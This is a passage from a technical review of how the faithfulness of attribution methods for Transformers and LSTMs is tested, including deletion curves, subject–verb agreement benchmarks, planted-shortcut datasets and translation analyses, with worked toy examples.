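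The difference in correlation is large enough to take seriously, and on SST it comes mostly from the later layers. Applying CP-LRP's treatment only in the first six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.29, while applying it only in the last six raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly better than applying it everywhere. This is consistent with the errors that arise when AttnLRP sends relevance through the softmax, but the experiment doesn't show which error causes the problem in those layers. On IMDB, the same changes left the correlation between 0.20 and 0.30, with no comparable benefit from the later layers.

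AttnLRP did better on film reviews in one paper, and CP-LRP did better in the other. This might be because BERT's feed-forward blocks have no gates, so the comparison on BERT tests only how the methods handle attention, while the one on LLaMA 2 also tests how they handle gates. The papers also used different models, training and ways of removing tokens, and any of these might explain the difference.

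### Two mentions of Lisbon

In the deletion test on IMDB, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores does much worse than LRP. This can happen when an input contains the same information twice.

Suppose a summariser reads the article that mentions Lisbon twice, and one attention head supplies the name. Both mentions have the same score and a value of 4, and the other tokens score so low that they get practically no weight. Each mention gets a weight of 0.5, so the head adds 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 to the logit of "Lisbon". The word "Portuguese" adds another 1 by a separate route and "the" adds nothing, so the logit is 5.

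If we mask out the first mention, the softmax gives the second a weight of 1. The head still adds 4, and the logit stays at 5. The logit also stays at 5 if we mask out only the second mention. Masking out both reduces the logit to 1. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0 for each mention, 1 for "Portuguese" and 0 for "the".

CP-LRP gives each mention a relevance of 2, "Portuguese" 1 and "the" 0. Removing tokens in this order gives logits of 5, 5, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 2.2. The reverse order gives 5, 5, 4, 4 and 0, an average of 3.6, so the deletion score is the difference, 1.4. The leave-one-out ranking puts "Portuguese" first and ties the other three tokens. Its deletion score is between −1.0 and 0.6, depending on how we break the tie. CP-LRP therefore does better in the deletion test, but its map's correlation with the leave-one-out scores is about −0.17, which is worse than no correlation.

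AttnLRP would give each mention a relevance of only 1, the same as "Portuguese", and the softmax's bias would absorb the other 2. So the choice of variant can change a ranking.

Film reviews usually state their verdict more than once, which may be why leave-one-out did so badly on the full reviews and much better on single sentences. You et al. suggest that longer texts have more correlated features. The cause could also be that they removed blocks of 16 tokens for the IMDB curves but single tokens for the leave-one-out scores. However, the LLaMA 2 results for AtMan, which also measures how the output changes when it suppresses tokens, fit the repetition explanation. AtMan did no better than random on film reviews, but found the answer 86% and 88% of the time on questions whose answer is in one place.

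You and colleagues treat leave-one-out scores as the ground truth for how much each token matters, but these scores only measure how the output changes when a token is removed. Suppose a model took the name Lisbon from its first mention in the input, but its summary would still name the city without that mention. Zero is then the right score for an editor who wants to know whether removing the mention would drop Lisbon from the summary, but the wrong score for a developer who wants to know where the name came from.

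No other set of scores would predict the effects of all three removals by adding up the scores of the removed tokens. Both mentions need a score of 0 to match the single removals, but their scores must add up to 4 to match the joint removal. The best compromise gives each mention 4/3, which is wrong by 4/3 in all three cases. Shapley values, which average a token's contribution over the orders in which the tokens could be added, give each mention 2 and predict only the joint removal correctly.

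The low correlations on IMDB are therefore weak evidence against LRP. The correlation test is more informative when a text is short and each piece of information appears once, as in many SST sentences. CP-LRP's advantage on SST probably means that its scores better match the effects of single words.

### How much text is left

More recent tests focus more on what remains after the removal. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) score each map twice. For disruption, they zero the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens and measure how far the probability of the correct next token falls. For recovery, they zero all the other embeddings instead and measure how much of the probability remains. They repeat both tests with different numbers of tokens, and the overall score is the recovery area minus the disruption area.

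Recovery can detect what disruption misses when information is redundant, as Xu and Durrett's "minister" example showed.

The paper's own method, LTP, is closely related to LRP but distinct from it. It passes the direction that corresponds to the target word backwards through the network. By default, it sends half of the signal in an attention head through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, and it splits the signal equally between the two sides of a feed-forward gate. LTP uses the same proportions as AttnLRP and adopts its softmax rule, so its maps should resemble AttnLRP's, although the main experiments do not compare LTP with any LRP variant.

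On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, LTP had the highest overall score on all three tasks:

- When the model completed factual statements, LTP scored 28.1. The best rival, the attention weights of the last layer, scored 19.6.
- On SQuAD questions it scored 74.8, and simply averaging the attention weights scored 72.4.
- On IMDB reviews it scored 30.2, and the best rival scored 11.9.

Averaged attention weights almost matched a far more elaborate method on SQuAD, which suggests that a test with a single short answer in the passage separates methods poorly. Reviews separate them better, but predictions on reviews are harder to disrupt. Zeroing tokens in LTP's order left a disruption area of 69 on IMDB, compared with 84 for a random order, as one would expect if a review's sentiment is spread over many words.

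Jantsch and colleagues varied how much of the signal goes through the content side of the network, meaning the values and the ungated side of the feed-forward blocks. On this test, which used factual statements, the maps of input tokens did best when this share was between 50% and 70%. A share of 100% corresponds to CP-LRP, which ignores what controls the attention, so including some of the control side helped here.

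A different problem affects tests that randomly keep or zero each word, with a higher chance of keeping words that the map scores highly, and then measure how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the original ones. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that maps with higher average scores do well on these tests simply because they keep more words. On IMDB reviews, random scores beat integrated gradients, an established method, 0.132 to 0.089, because they kept an average of 80 words instead of 18.

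Huang and Chan fix this by raising every score in a map to the same power, chosen so that the test keeps the same expected share of words for every map. With scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, the test would keep 1.1 of three words on average. Raising the scores to the power of ½ gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so the test keeps 1.6 words on average and the ranking of the words stays the same. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

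With this control, random maps were on average the worst at identifying words that preserve the output when kept, on both Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The opposite test, which removes highly scored words, remained unconvincing because random maps beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan also note that the methods generally beat random maps only at shares above one half.

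They didn't test LRP, and the deletion curves for AttnLRP and CP-LRP don't have this flaw, because every method removes the same number of tokens at each step. But in one variant that matters for LRP, they freeze the attention weights at their values for the complete text before removing words. If we freeze both weights at 0.5 in the Lisbon example and zero the value of one mention, the head's output drops from 4 to 2. That drop equals the mention's relevance under CP-LRP, which also treats the weights as constants. With attention recomputed, the drop was 0. A test with frozen attention would tend to favour CP-LRP, whether or not the real model would shift its attention.

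### Texts with holes

The main objection to all these tests is that a text with missing words is unlike anything the model saw in training. If the output changes, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Either could explain why the summariser's output collapsed into unknown-word tokens in 2019. Zeroed embeddings are especially odd inputs, because no word has an embedding of zeros.

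Using two curves deals with some of this. If every removal lowers the logit by an extra 0.5 just because the text has become stranger, both curves fall by the same additional amount at each step, and the area between them doesn't change. Achtibat and colleagues chose this area as their score partly for that reason. Their random rankings scored almost exactly 0 while AttnLRP scored 2.50 and 10.93, so LLaMA 2's output depended heavily on which tokens were missing.

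The damage cancels only if it is the same for every token, though, and removing some tokens probably does more damage than removing others. When Achtibat and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 about the 1922 Everest expedition, CP-LRP gave a lot of relevance to the marker that opens every text. Language models rarely if ever process a text without this marker, so removing it might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the question, and a map that ranked it first would score better because of that disruption. Jantsch and colleagues took some precautions against such effects. They did not remove special markers from the factual statements, and on SQuAD and IMDB they zeroed only tokens in the passage or review.

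They also compared LTP with activation patching, which replaces the activity of one part of a network with its activity on another input, so the new values come from a real text rather than being zeros. Across 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1, LTP's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the effects of patching. This is reassuring, but the comparison covered heads rather than input tokens and used 200 examples of one narrow task.

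Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a stricter standard. They call an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance and the model's training included the kind of input that the intervention creates. Zeroing a token therefore counts as evidence only if the model's training included zeroed tokens.

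They built a model, Steerling-8B, that meets this requirement. It was trained to restore texts in which a special mask token had replaced random words, so it has seen the mask in every kind of position and has learned to treat it as "no information here". A text with a masked word is therefore an ordinary input for it. Models such as LLaMA 2 and Llama 3.1 were trained only to continue complete texts and have no such token, so none of the deletion results on them would count under this requirement.

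That proposal seems too strict. A model can respond sensibly to inputs it never saw in training, and the gap between AttnLRP and random rankings is hard to explain otherwise. But the proposal is right that those results leave uncertain how much of each score comes from lost information.

Training with masks also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If we mask one mention of Lisbon, a model can still take the name from the other. A model trained with masks may even be able to infer the masked word from its context, which would make removing single tokens less informative. Madsen and colleagues also compute their input maps with integrated gradients rather than by removing tokens. They follow a path from the mask's embedding to the word's embedding, and the model was trained on both ends of that path but not on the mixtures in between.

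The standard is easier to meet for encoder-decoder models than for LLaMA 2. BART and T5 were pretrained to restore texts in which markers replaced missing words, so they have already been trained on source texts that contain markers. However, pretraining hid only a minority of the words, and later training on summaries or questions used complete texts, so a test that removed most of an article would still go beyond what they were trained on. A deletion test on Flan-T5 that used the model's own markers and removed a modest share of the tokens would largely avoid the objection. It could also cover answers longer than one token, where the target prefix starts to affect the prediction.

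## Tests on tasks where the right input is known

Removal tests have to alter the text. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a task in which they already know which token decides the answer, then checking whether the map gives that token the most relevance. Each example needs only one map.

Such a test depends on researchers correctly identifying the token that decides the model's output. The model may solve the task without the token a person would need. In some tests, researchers use grammar to identify the deciding token. In others, they plant the evidence in the data or set the network's weights by hand so that they know how it works.

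### Singular or plural

An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject. After "The key to the rooms", a language model should give "is" a higher probability than "are", because the subject is "key". Arras and colleagues (2025) used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences of this kind. Each has one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, so a model that copied the number of the nearest noun would often fail. They tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. GPT-2 and Llama were given the sentence up to the verb, while BERT was given the whole sentence with a mask in place of the verb.

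Each map explains the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, such as "is" minus "are", which largely cancels out whatever makes any verb likely at that point. The test included only the 92% to 97% of sentences for which the model preferred the correct form. A parser identified the subject that the map should highlight.

Suppose the difference is 3, and a map divides it into 0.5 for "The", 2 for "key", 1 for "to", 0.5 for "the" and −1 for "rooms". The paper's four metrics score this map as follows:

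- The top-two hit rate counts how often the subject is among the two tokens with the highest relevance. "Key" is, so this map is a hit.
- The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the subject's position in the ranking. "Key" comes first, so the score is 1.
- Relevance mass is the subject's share of all positive relevance, here 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.
- Per-token accuracy assumes that the subject should have positive relevance and every other token zero or negative relevance. Only "key" and "rooms" meet that expectation, so the score is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

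These are the top-two hit rates:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
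| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

The paper calls CP-LRP "LRP". ALTI-Logit also divides the logit into contributions and treats attention weights as constants, but it doesn't pass relevance back through the feed-forward blocks. Random maps do better on GPT-2 and Llama than on BERT because the input sentences are shorter, at about 11 tokens compared with 30 for BERT.

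Both LRP variants did far better than random maps on all six models. Gradient × input did much worse than the LRP variants, so the few operations they modify matter a great deal.

The ranking of the methods changed with the model family. AttnLRP clearly led on both Llama models but came third on both GPT-2 models, behind ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain this, since the models consist mostly of similar parts. The gates in Llama's feed-forward blocks may contribute, because AttnLRP's rule for gates accounted for about half of its lead over CP-LRP in the deletion test on film reviews with LLaMA 2. But gates can't be the whole explanation, because AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on BERT but not on GPT-2, and neither model has them.

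The marker that opens a text may also play a part, because it takes one of the top two places when it ranks high. ALTI-Logit gave it high relevance in five example maps for Llama-3.2-1B, as CP-LRP had on LLaMA 2 in the question about Everest. The shortest GPT-2 inputs were one token shorter than the shortest Llama inputs, which suggests that GPT-2 received no marker. If so, the marker would not have lowered the two methods' scores there. This is a guess, but one could check it by leaving the marker out of the ranking.

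The results don't settle which LRP variant is better either. On BERT, AttnLRP found the subject more often than CP-LRP did, but You and colleagues had found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out scores in BERT classifiers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) masked tokens in 60 cases where language models had failed and found that the two variants performed about equally.

### When the expected answer is wrong

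The other metrics measure how much relevance fell outside the subject. On average, no method put more than 41% of its positive relevance on the subject in any model. AttnLRP's per-token accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.382, below the 0.501 of random maps. Arras and colleagues conclude that the assumption behind this metric is wrong, since a map needn't change sign between the subject and the other words. The low shares could mean that the maps spread relevance over words that didn't matter, or that the models did use other words.

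A benchmark can mislabel the subject of a sentence. Ferrando and colleagues built a similar benchmark in 2023, but they took the first subject in each sentence as the expected answer. In "When the guests arrive, the key to the rooms is ready", that would be "guests", although "is" agrees with "key", so a map that correctly highlighted "key" would have counted as a failure. On GPT-2 small, correcting the labels raised ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank from about 0.60 to 0.81. This difference is about twice the gap between ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP on the same model and metric, so an error in the benchmark can matter more than the choice of method. The corrected labels come from a parser that makes occasional mistakes, though Arras and colleagues doubt that these noticeably affect the comparison.

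A correct label doesn't fully solve the problem, because a sentence can contain several clues. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives the example "few if any events in history", which should be followed by "are". The subject is "events", but "few" is enough to show that the verb is plural. A map that highlights "few" counts as a miss even if the model relied on that word. BERT has more clues because it also sees the words after the verb. If the sentence about the key continued with "itself", that word would also indicate a singular verb.

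When a map misses the labeled input, either the map or the label may therefore be wrong, and the score doesn't show which. Scores can still be useful for comparing methods, as Poerner and colleagues argue, because every method is tested against the same faulty labels. This is reasonable if the errors affect all methods equally, but it could fail if one method is better than the others at finding clues that the network uses and the labels omit.

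Poerner and colleagues ran their own agreement test on four small recurrent networks that predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They used LRP with the signal-take-all rule for gates. When the network was right, the word with the highest relevance was the subject in 86% to 91% of cases, compared with 27% for a random choice. But always choosing the word just before the verb was right about 66% of the time, which means many of the sentences were easy. The 2025 benchmark avoids this problem by requiring other nouns between the subject and the verb.

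Maps can also be tested on the network's wrong predictions. If a network expects a plural verb after a singular subject, another plural noun may have misled it, and a faithful map should highlight that noun. In these cases, LRP's top word was a noun of the predicted number (singular or plural) 52% to 63% of the time, compared with about 12% for a random choice. Developers would want a map to show what misled the network, but LRP was clearly less reliable here than on the correct predictions.

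### Evidence planted in the input

Researchers have more control if they put the evidence into the text themselves. Poerner and colleagues did this with "hybrid documents". They shuffled sentences from many newsgroup posts, joined ten at a time and had a classifier predict the topic of each mixture. If the classifier predicted electronics, the word with the highest relevance score should come from a post about electronics. Each sentence stays intact, so this test avoids the broken grammar of deletion tests, although the document as a whole makes no sense.

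LRP's top word came from the right kind of post in 79% to 89% of cases across five network types, compared with about 20% for a random choice. On restaurant and business reviews, the figures were 84% to 92% for LRP and 66% to 70% for a random choice. The random figure is high because the reviews had only two classes, positive and negative, so most sentences in a mixture came from reviews of the predicted class. Poerner and colleagues' own method, LIMSSE, did slightly better than LRP on most of these tests, but it runs the classifier on 3,000 short snippets of each text and found the subject only 62% to 67% of the time in the agreement test. Poerner and colleagues concluded that LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, were the most consistent.

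The labels are rough, since a positive review can contain a complaint. Human labels can also mislead. Poerner and colleagues compared some maps with a person's lists of relevant words. In one post about electronics, LRP highlighted the surname "Kolstad", which was not on the person's list. The name appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so the classifier had probably learned to associate it with the topic. The map may well be faithful, even though it looks wrong to a reader.

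Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, went further by checking that the model used the planted evidence. They added artificial tokens to existing sets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, one token always means that the label is 0 and another that it is 1. In harder versions, a token counts only if a second token is also present, or the order of two tokens determines the label. They trained one model on data that included such examples and another on the original data.

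Every text in one test set contained a planted clue that determined the label. Models trained with the clues were right at least 99.7% of the time on this set, while models trained without them were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Nothing else in the texts predicted the label, so the successful models must have relied on the planted tokens. A map that misses those tokens is wrong, whereas a miss in the agreement test is weaker evidence of a faulty map.

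Bastings and colleagues didn't test LRP, but their results for other methods are a reason not to generalise from one network to another. They tested the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of masking random words. The size of the gradient identified the planted tokens almost perfectly in BERT, scoring at least 0.99 on seven of nine tests, but it scored about 0.5 on six of the nine tests in an LSTM. Gradient × input found every single-token clue in the LSTM, but only 29% of them in BERT on short film reviews. Success on easy clues didn't carry over to harder ones either, as gradient × input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 in the LSTM on long reviews when the clue consisted of a token and its context.

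CP-LRP and AttnLRP change what gradient × input computes inside attention and normalisation, so the poor scores of gradient × input on BERT are weak evidence about how well these two variants work. Bastings and colleagues published their models and data, so testing both variants on them would be straightforward. A good result might not carry over to ordinary text, where most words are weaker clues than an artificial token that always determines the label.

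### Arithmetic with a known answer

Tests on planted tokens check only whether the map highlights the right place. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* also checked the amounts of relevance. In its simplest task, an LSTM reads a sequence of numbers and adds two of them. These two occupy a different slot in the input from the others, so the network can tell which to add. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, the output is 1.5, and the map should give them relevances of 0.9 and 0.6 and everything else zero. In a second task, the network subtracts the later number from the earlier one, so the output is 0.3 and the correct relevances are 0.9 and −0.6.

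The researchers trained 50 LSTMs for each task and tried four LRP rules for the products of gates and signals. The table gives correlations between relevance and the actual value in pairs, first for the earlier number and then for the later one. It also includes occlusion, a leave-one-out score, for comparison.

| Method | Addition: correlations | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share of relevance on the two numbers |
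|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.985 and −0.993 | 99% |
| LRP, half-and-half | 0.290 and 0.515 | 0.077 and −0.289 | 42% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.008 and 0.101 | 0.031 and −0.084 | 15% |
| Occlusion | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.990 and −0.690 | 25% |

The signal-take-all rule was almost perfect on both tasks, and the other LRP rules failed. The team included developers of the signal-take-all rule, but the task has an exact answer that anyone can check. The proportional rule, which divides relevance according to the sizes of the gate and the signal, produced maps that were almost unrelated to the numbers. It comes from a 2017 paper by Ding and colleagues, who used it to explain a translation model and checked their maps only by eye.

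The half-and-half rule may do badly here because a gate in the LSTM multiplies the memory at every word, and the rule halves the memory's relevance each time. A number that entered the memory ten words before the end keeps at most 1/1,024 of the relevance that would otherwise reach it through the memory. This fits the higher correlations for the later number, which passes through fewer gates. AttnLRP uses the same rule successfully in Transformers, which have no such chain of gates because attention can reach any earlier word in one step.

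Occlusion did badly on subtraction, probably because every training input had contained exactly two relevant numbers and the networks became unreliable when one was missing. A leave-one-out comparison on this task would therefore have given the correct map a poor score.

The researchers call this test necessary but not sufficient, and these networks had only one memory cell. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), the signal-take-all rule gave worse results when the LSTM had more memory cells, probably because larger networks also store the numbers' values in their gates, which receive no relevance under this rule. The news summariser of Tuckey and colleagues had 254 cells and used the same rule, so its maps may contain this error.

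In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set every network weight by hand, so we know how the networks work. One task is to decide whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. The string "aacb" qualifies because of the "a"s and the "b", and the "c" is irrelevant. Hao built two networks that solve this perfectly, one that counts the letters and one that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads.

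Hao tested LRP and four other methods, and all five produced wrong maps for some of the networks. On "aacb", the maps typically highlighted the "c" or missed one of the "a"s. Values that rounded to zero could also make LRP's whole map zero. This may be rarer in trained networks, because Hao used very large weights to force the gates fully open. The expected maps are also debatable. The two "a"s in "aacb" are redundant, like the two mentions of Lisbon, so a map that highlights only one of them isn't obviously wrong.

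### Word alignments in translation

None of these networks translates or summarizes text. For translation, the obvious reference is a set of word alignments, in which people mark the source word for each translated word. An annotator would link "sleeps" to the French "dort", and a map for "sleeps" would score well if "dort" had the highest relevance.

A word alignment records which words a person considers equivalent, so comparing a saliency map with it measures the map's plausibility. The ending of "sleeps" depends on the subject being singular, which the model can get from "chat" in the source or from "cat" in the target prefix. A faithful map might highlight either word, and would then score worse against the alignment. Some words have no counterpart in the source, such as "does" in "does not sleep", which is there only because English grammar requires it.

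Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, designed a test that covers every output word. For each word a translation model chose, they took the few source words and the few prefix words that an explanation method ranked highest. They then trained new, smaller models to predict the same choice from those words alone. If the new models predict it well, the method has probably selected useful words. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the new model is still choosing between, so lower is better.

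On one Transformer, the words chosen by leaving out one word at a time gave a perplexity of 5.5, compared with 10.7 for the size of the gradient, 13.8 for attention and 119.5 for gradient × input. Li and colleagues also masked the unselected words and ran the original translation model. The perplexities were far higher, from 54.3 to 13,400, which they attribute to a mismatch with the complete sentences the model was trained on. Training a new model on the selected words avoids this mismatch.

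Li and colleagues did not test LRP, and their test wouldn't settle the main disagreement between LRP variants in translation. It selects the same number of words from the source as from the prefix, whatever their total relevance. CP-LRP could therefore give the prefix far too little relevance without lowering its score, as long as it ranked the prefix words correctly. A good score also doesn't prove that the original model used the selected words, since the new model may predict the same output from them in a different way.

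Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, computed maps from an existing translation model, the teacher, and fed them into the attention of a new model, the student, while it learned to translate. A better map should help the student more. They tested eight methods on translation into English from German, French and Arabic, with 220,000 sentence pairs for each language. They also left out LRP.

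The student scored 25.8 on BLEU for German without any maps. Maps made from the teacher's attention weights raised this to 45.8, gradient × input maps to 33.7, and the weakest method's maps to 29.1. The gains are so large because the researchers computed each map for the reference translation and gave it to the student during testing as well, so the map could reveal something about the correct answer. A real translator would not have this help, and the researchers use the scores only to compare methods.

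It's unclear what the test measures, even as a comparison. The gains came from adding the maps to the encoder's attention. They mostly disappeared when the researchers added the maps to cross-attention instead, even though information about which source word matters for each output word should help most there. In cross-attention, the attention maps lowered the German score slightly, to 25.6. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect this is because the student's translation diverges from the reference while the map stays tied to it.

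They also trained another Transformer to reproduce the maps, and found that the maps it reproduced most accurately were generally the ones that helped the student most. So a method can do well because its maps are in a form that a Transformer learns easily, as attention weights are. A bad result for LRP on this test might mean only that its maps were hard for the student to use.

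## Averages over translation data

Word alignments don't measure how much a translation model relied on the words it had already written, and nobody has a reference that does. Several groups have used LRP to estimate this and other properties of translation models. They were studying the models and mostly assumed LRP was reliable. Their findings still help us evaluate LRP, because we can compare them with what other researchers learned about similar models using other methods.

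### Maps of single translations

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network with attention on 1.25 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences. They computed relevance for the output words and for points inside the network, such as the attention average and the decoder's memory, and used the maps to investigate translation mistakes.

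One Chinese sentence reports that the Pakistani president won votes of confidence in the senate and the house. The model ended its translation at "senate", leaving out the house. At that step the attention weights pointed to the untranslated word for "house", but most of the relevance at the output fell on "senate" and on the marker that ends the source sentence. A developer might conclude that the model stopped because "senate" was a plausible place to end the translation.

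Another translation began "in the history of the history of the history". In the map for the second "history", the English "the" just before it and two Chinese words had relevance, so the prefix may have helped cause the loop. In a third case the model dropped a "not", although the Chinese word for it had the highest attention weight and the highest relevance.

These readings are sensible, but the paper gives only one example for most kinds of mistake and doesn't test the maps. It also uses the proportional rule for products, which failed the later arithmetic test. So the maps are best treated as guesses about what went wrong.

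### Ranking attention heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used averages rather than single sentences to study which of the 48 attention heads in a Transformer's encoder matter for translating English into Russian, German and French. They passed relevance back from the logit of each output word as far as the heads. A head's score was its share of the relevance in its layer, averaged over every word the model generated for a set of sentences.

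In each layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the rest, and many of these had a role the researchers could identify. Some almost always attended to the word before or after. Others linked verbs with their subjects or objects. The top head in the first layer focused on rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it attended most to the rarest word in 66% of sentences that contained an uncommon one.

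The researchers then tested which heads the model could do without. They gave each head a gate that was open or closed for all sentences, and continued training with a penalty on open gates. With 38 of the 48 heads closed, the English–Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU. On subtitles, the loss was 0.25 BLEU with all but four heads closed. The heads with recognisable roles closed last, and every role was still present when 17 heads remained. The researchers conclude that the pruning results support the LRP results.

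Pruning confirms that few heads matter and that the roles common among high-relevance heads are important. It doesn't confirm the ranking itself, because the paper never compares pruning order with relevance head by head. Such a comparison would be difficult because relevance was measured as a share within one layer, while pruning selected among heads from all layers. The encoder also kept learning as heads were pruned, and some roles moved to other heads, so heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track syntax too.

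A simpler measure, the average size of a head's largest attention weight, would have done nearly as well as LRP, since the two mostly agreed. The clear exception was the rare-word head, which had high relevance but spread its attention widely. Pruning preserved that head's role, which favours LRP in this case.

### The balance between source and prefix

Voita and colleagues adapted LRP to the Transformer and trained English–French models on random samples of 1 to 30 million sentence pairs. They averaged each analysis over 1,000 pairs with fixed source and target lengths, for example 20 and 23 tokens, so that the tenth output token is equally far from the end in every pair. Other lengths gave the same patterns.

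The source's share of the relevance was measured for each output position, and entropy was used to measure how widely relevance spreads over the source tokens. If four tokens share the relevance equally, the entropy is 2 bits. If one token has 70% and the others 10% each, it is about 1.36 bits.

The source's share of relevance fell as the translation grew, with a large drop at the end marker. Voita and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next and gives the model more text to stay consistent with. Relevance spread over more of the source until about two thirds of the way through the translation, then became more focused again.

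They next changed the prefix that the model continued. The model used the source more when continuing its own translations than when continuing human ones, perhaps because its own are simpler. When the prefix was the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, even a single token of it greatly reduced the source's share of the relevance, and the remaining relevance spread widely over the source.

The next experiment varied the training method. Translation models normally learn from correct prefixes, but in use their prefixes are their own output, which can contain mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Minimum risk training avoids it by having the model generate candidate translations and adjusting the weights to reduce the expected error of whole sentences. With random prefixes, the model trained this way had the highest source share and the most focused source relevance.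 Another method, word dropout, replaces 10% of the training tokens with random ones. Word dropout raised the source share when applied to the prefix and lowered it when applied to the source.

More training data also generally raised the source's share and made relevance more focused. During training, the source's share first fell and relevance became more concentrated, then both trends reversed, and after that little changed. After about 20,000 batches of training examples, the distribution of relevance was already close to its final state. These stages resemble those that other researchers found by tracking an image classifier's gradients and weights, although a resemblance between such different networks is weak evidence.

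### How far the agreement supports LRP

A translation model hallucinates when it writes fluent text that has little or nothing to do with the source. Wang and Sennrich reported in 2020 that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations. They suspected that ordinary training makes models rely too much on the prefix, but they hadn't measured that reliance. The relevance results fit their explanation, which would be surprising if relevance were noise.

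The dropout results may be better evidence, because we can predict which way the share should move. A model often trained on damaged prefixes or damaged sources should learn to rely on them less. LRP showed the expected change in both cases when the prefixes were random, but source dropout made no noticeable difference with the model's own prefixes.

The support is indirect because the hallucination argument assumes both that the source's share tracks how much the model uses the source and that hallucination comes from using it too little. A matching result supports the two assumptions together, but a mismatch wouldn't have shown which was wrong. A more direct test would replace the source sentence and check whether the next word changes. If the model ignores the source after a random prefix, the word should usually stay the same. Voita and colleagues report no such test.

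### Errors that averaging removes and errors it keeps

In *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, an account of the work, Voita warns that relevance can be inaccurate for individual predictions and gives this as the reason for studying averages. Voita also makes no claims about absolute percentages and looks only at how the patterns change. This is more cautious than the paper's disputed claim that relevance measures proportions of influence.

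Averaging reduces errors that go in different directions for different sentences. If the source's share in a single map is typically wrong by 0.2 in either direction, the average over 1,000 independent sentences is typically wrong by about 0.006. But if the rules always give the source 0.1 too much, the average is also 0.1 too high, no matter how many sentences it includes.

Comparing two models can remove an error that is the same for both. Suppose the true source shares are 0.5 and 0.6. If both estimates are 0.1 too high, they become 0.6 and 0.7, and the difference is still right. If the first estimate is 0.1 too high and the second is 0.25 too high, the estimated difference is 0.25 instead of 0.1.

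The Taylor formula for the softmax may cause an error that varies in this way. In the attention head with scores of 1.1 for "dort" and 0 for "chat", the formula sent about 65% of the relevance of the weight on "dort" to that word's own score. If the scores are 5 and 0, the attention on "dort" rises from 75% to over 99%, but its score receives only 53%. Sharper attention therefore produces a flatter map by this route. If more training data makes attention sharper, the error would make relevance look less focused, so the finding that relevance becomes more focused may well hold despite the error. The direction of the error in the source's share is harder to predict.

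Averaging may not remove even the error that Voita gives as an example, which is that relevance propagation can underestimate small contributions. If this happened regularly, large contributions would be overestimated, because the shares must add up to 1. Every map, and therefore the average, would then look more focused than it should.

Voita and colleagues chose to count only positive contributions based on how plausible the maps looked, and this choice also affects every map. If the model does something that looks unreasonable, choosing the rule this way could hide it, and averaging over more sentences wouldn't reveal it. The paper doesn't show whether its trends would hold under a different rule.

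An average can also be correct without matching any single prediction. A mean source share of 0.6 could come from words that all have a share of 0.6, or from equal numbers of content words at 0.9 and function words at 0.3.

### A rival method for single predictions

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called ALTI+ to split the credit for each individual prediction between the source and the prefix. ALTI+ writes each attention block's output as a sum of vectors, one per input token, and gives more credit to vectors closer to the sum. Unlike layer-wise relevance propagation, it doesn't send a score backwards through the network.

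Suppose a block outputs (3, 1), the sum of (2, 1) from one token and (1, 0) from another. ALTI+ measures distance by adding up the absolute differences, so the first vector is 1 away from the output and the second is 3 away. The output has a size of 3 + 1 = 4. Subtracting each distance from this size gives 3 and 1, so the tokens contribute 75% and 25%.

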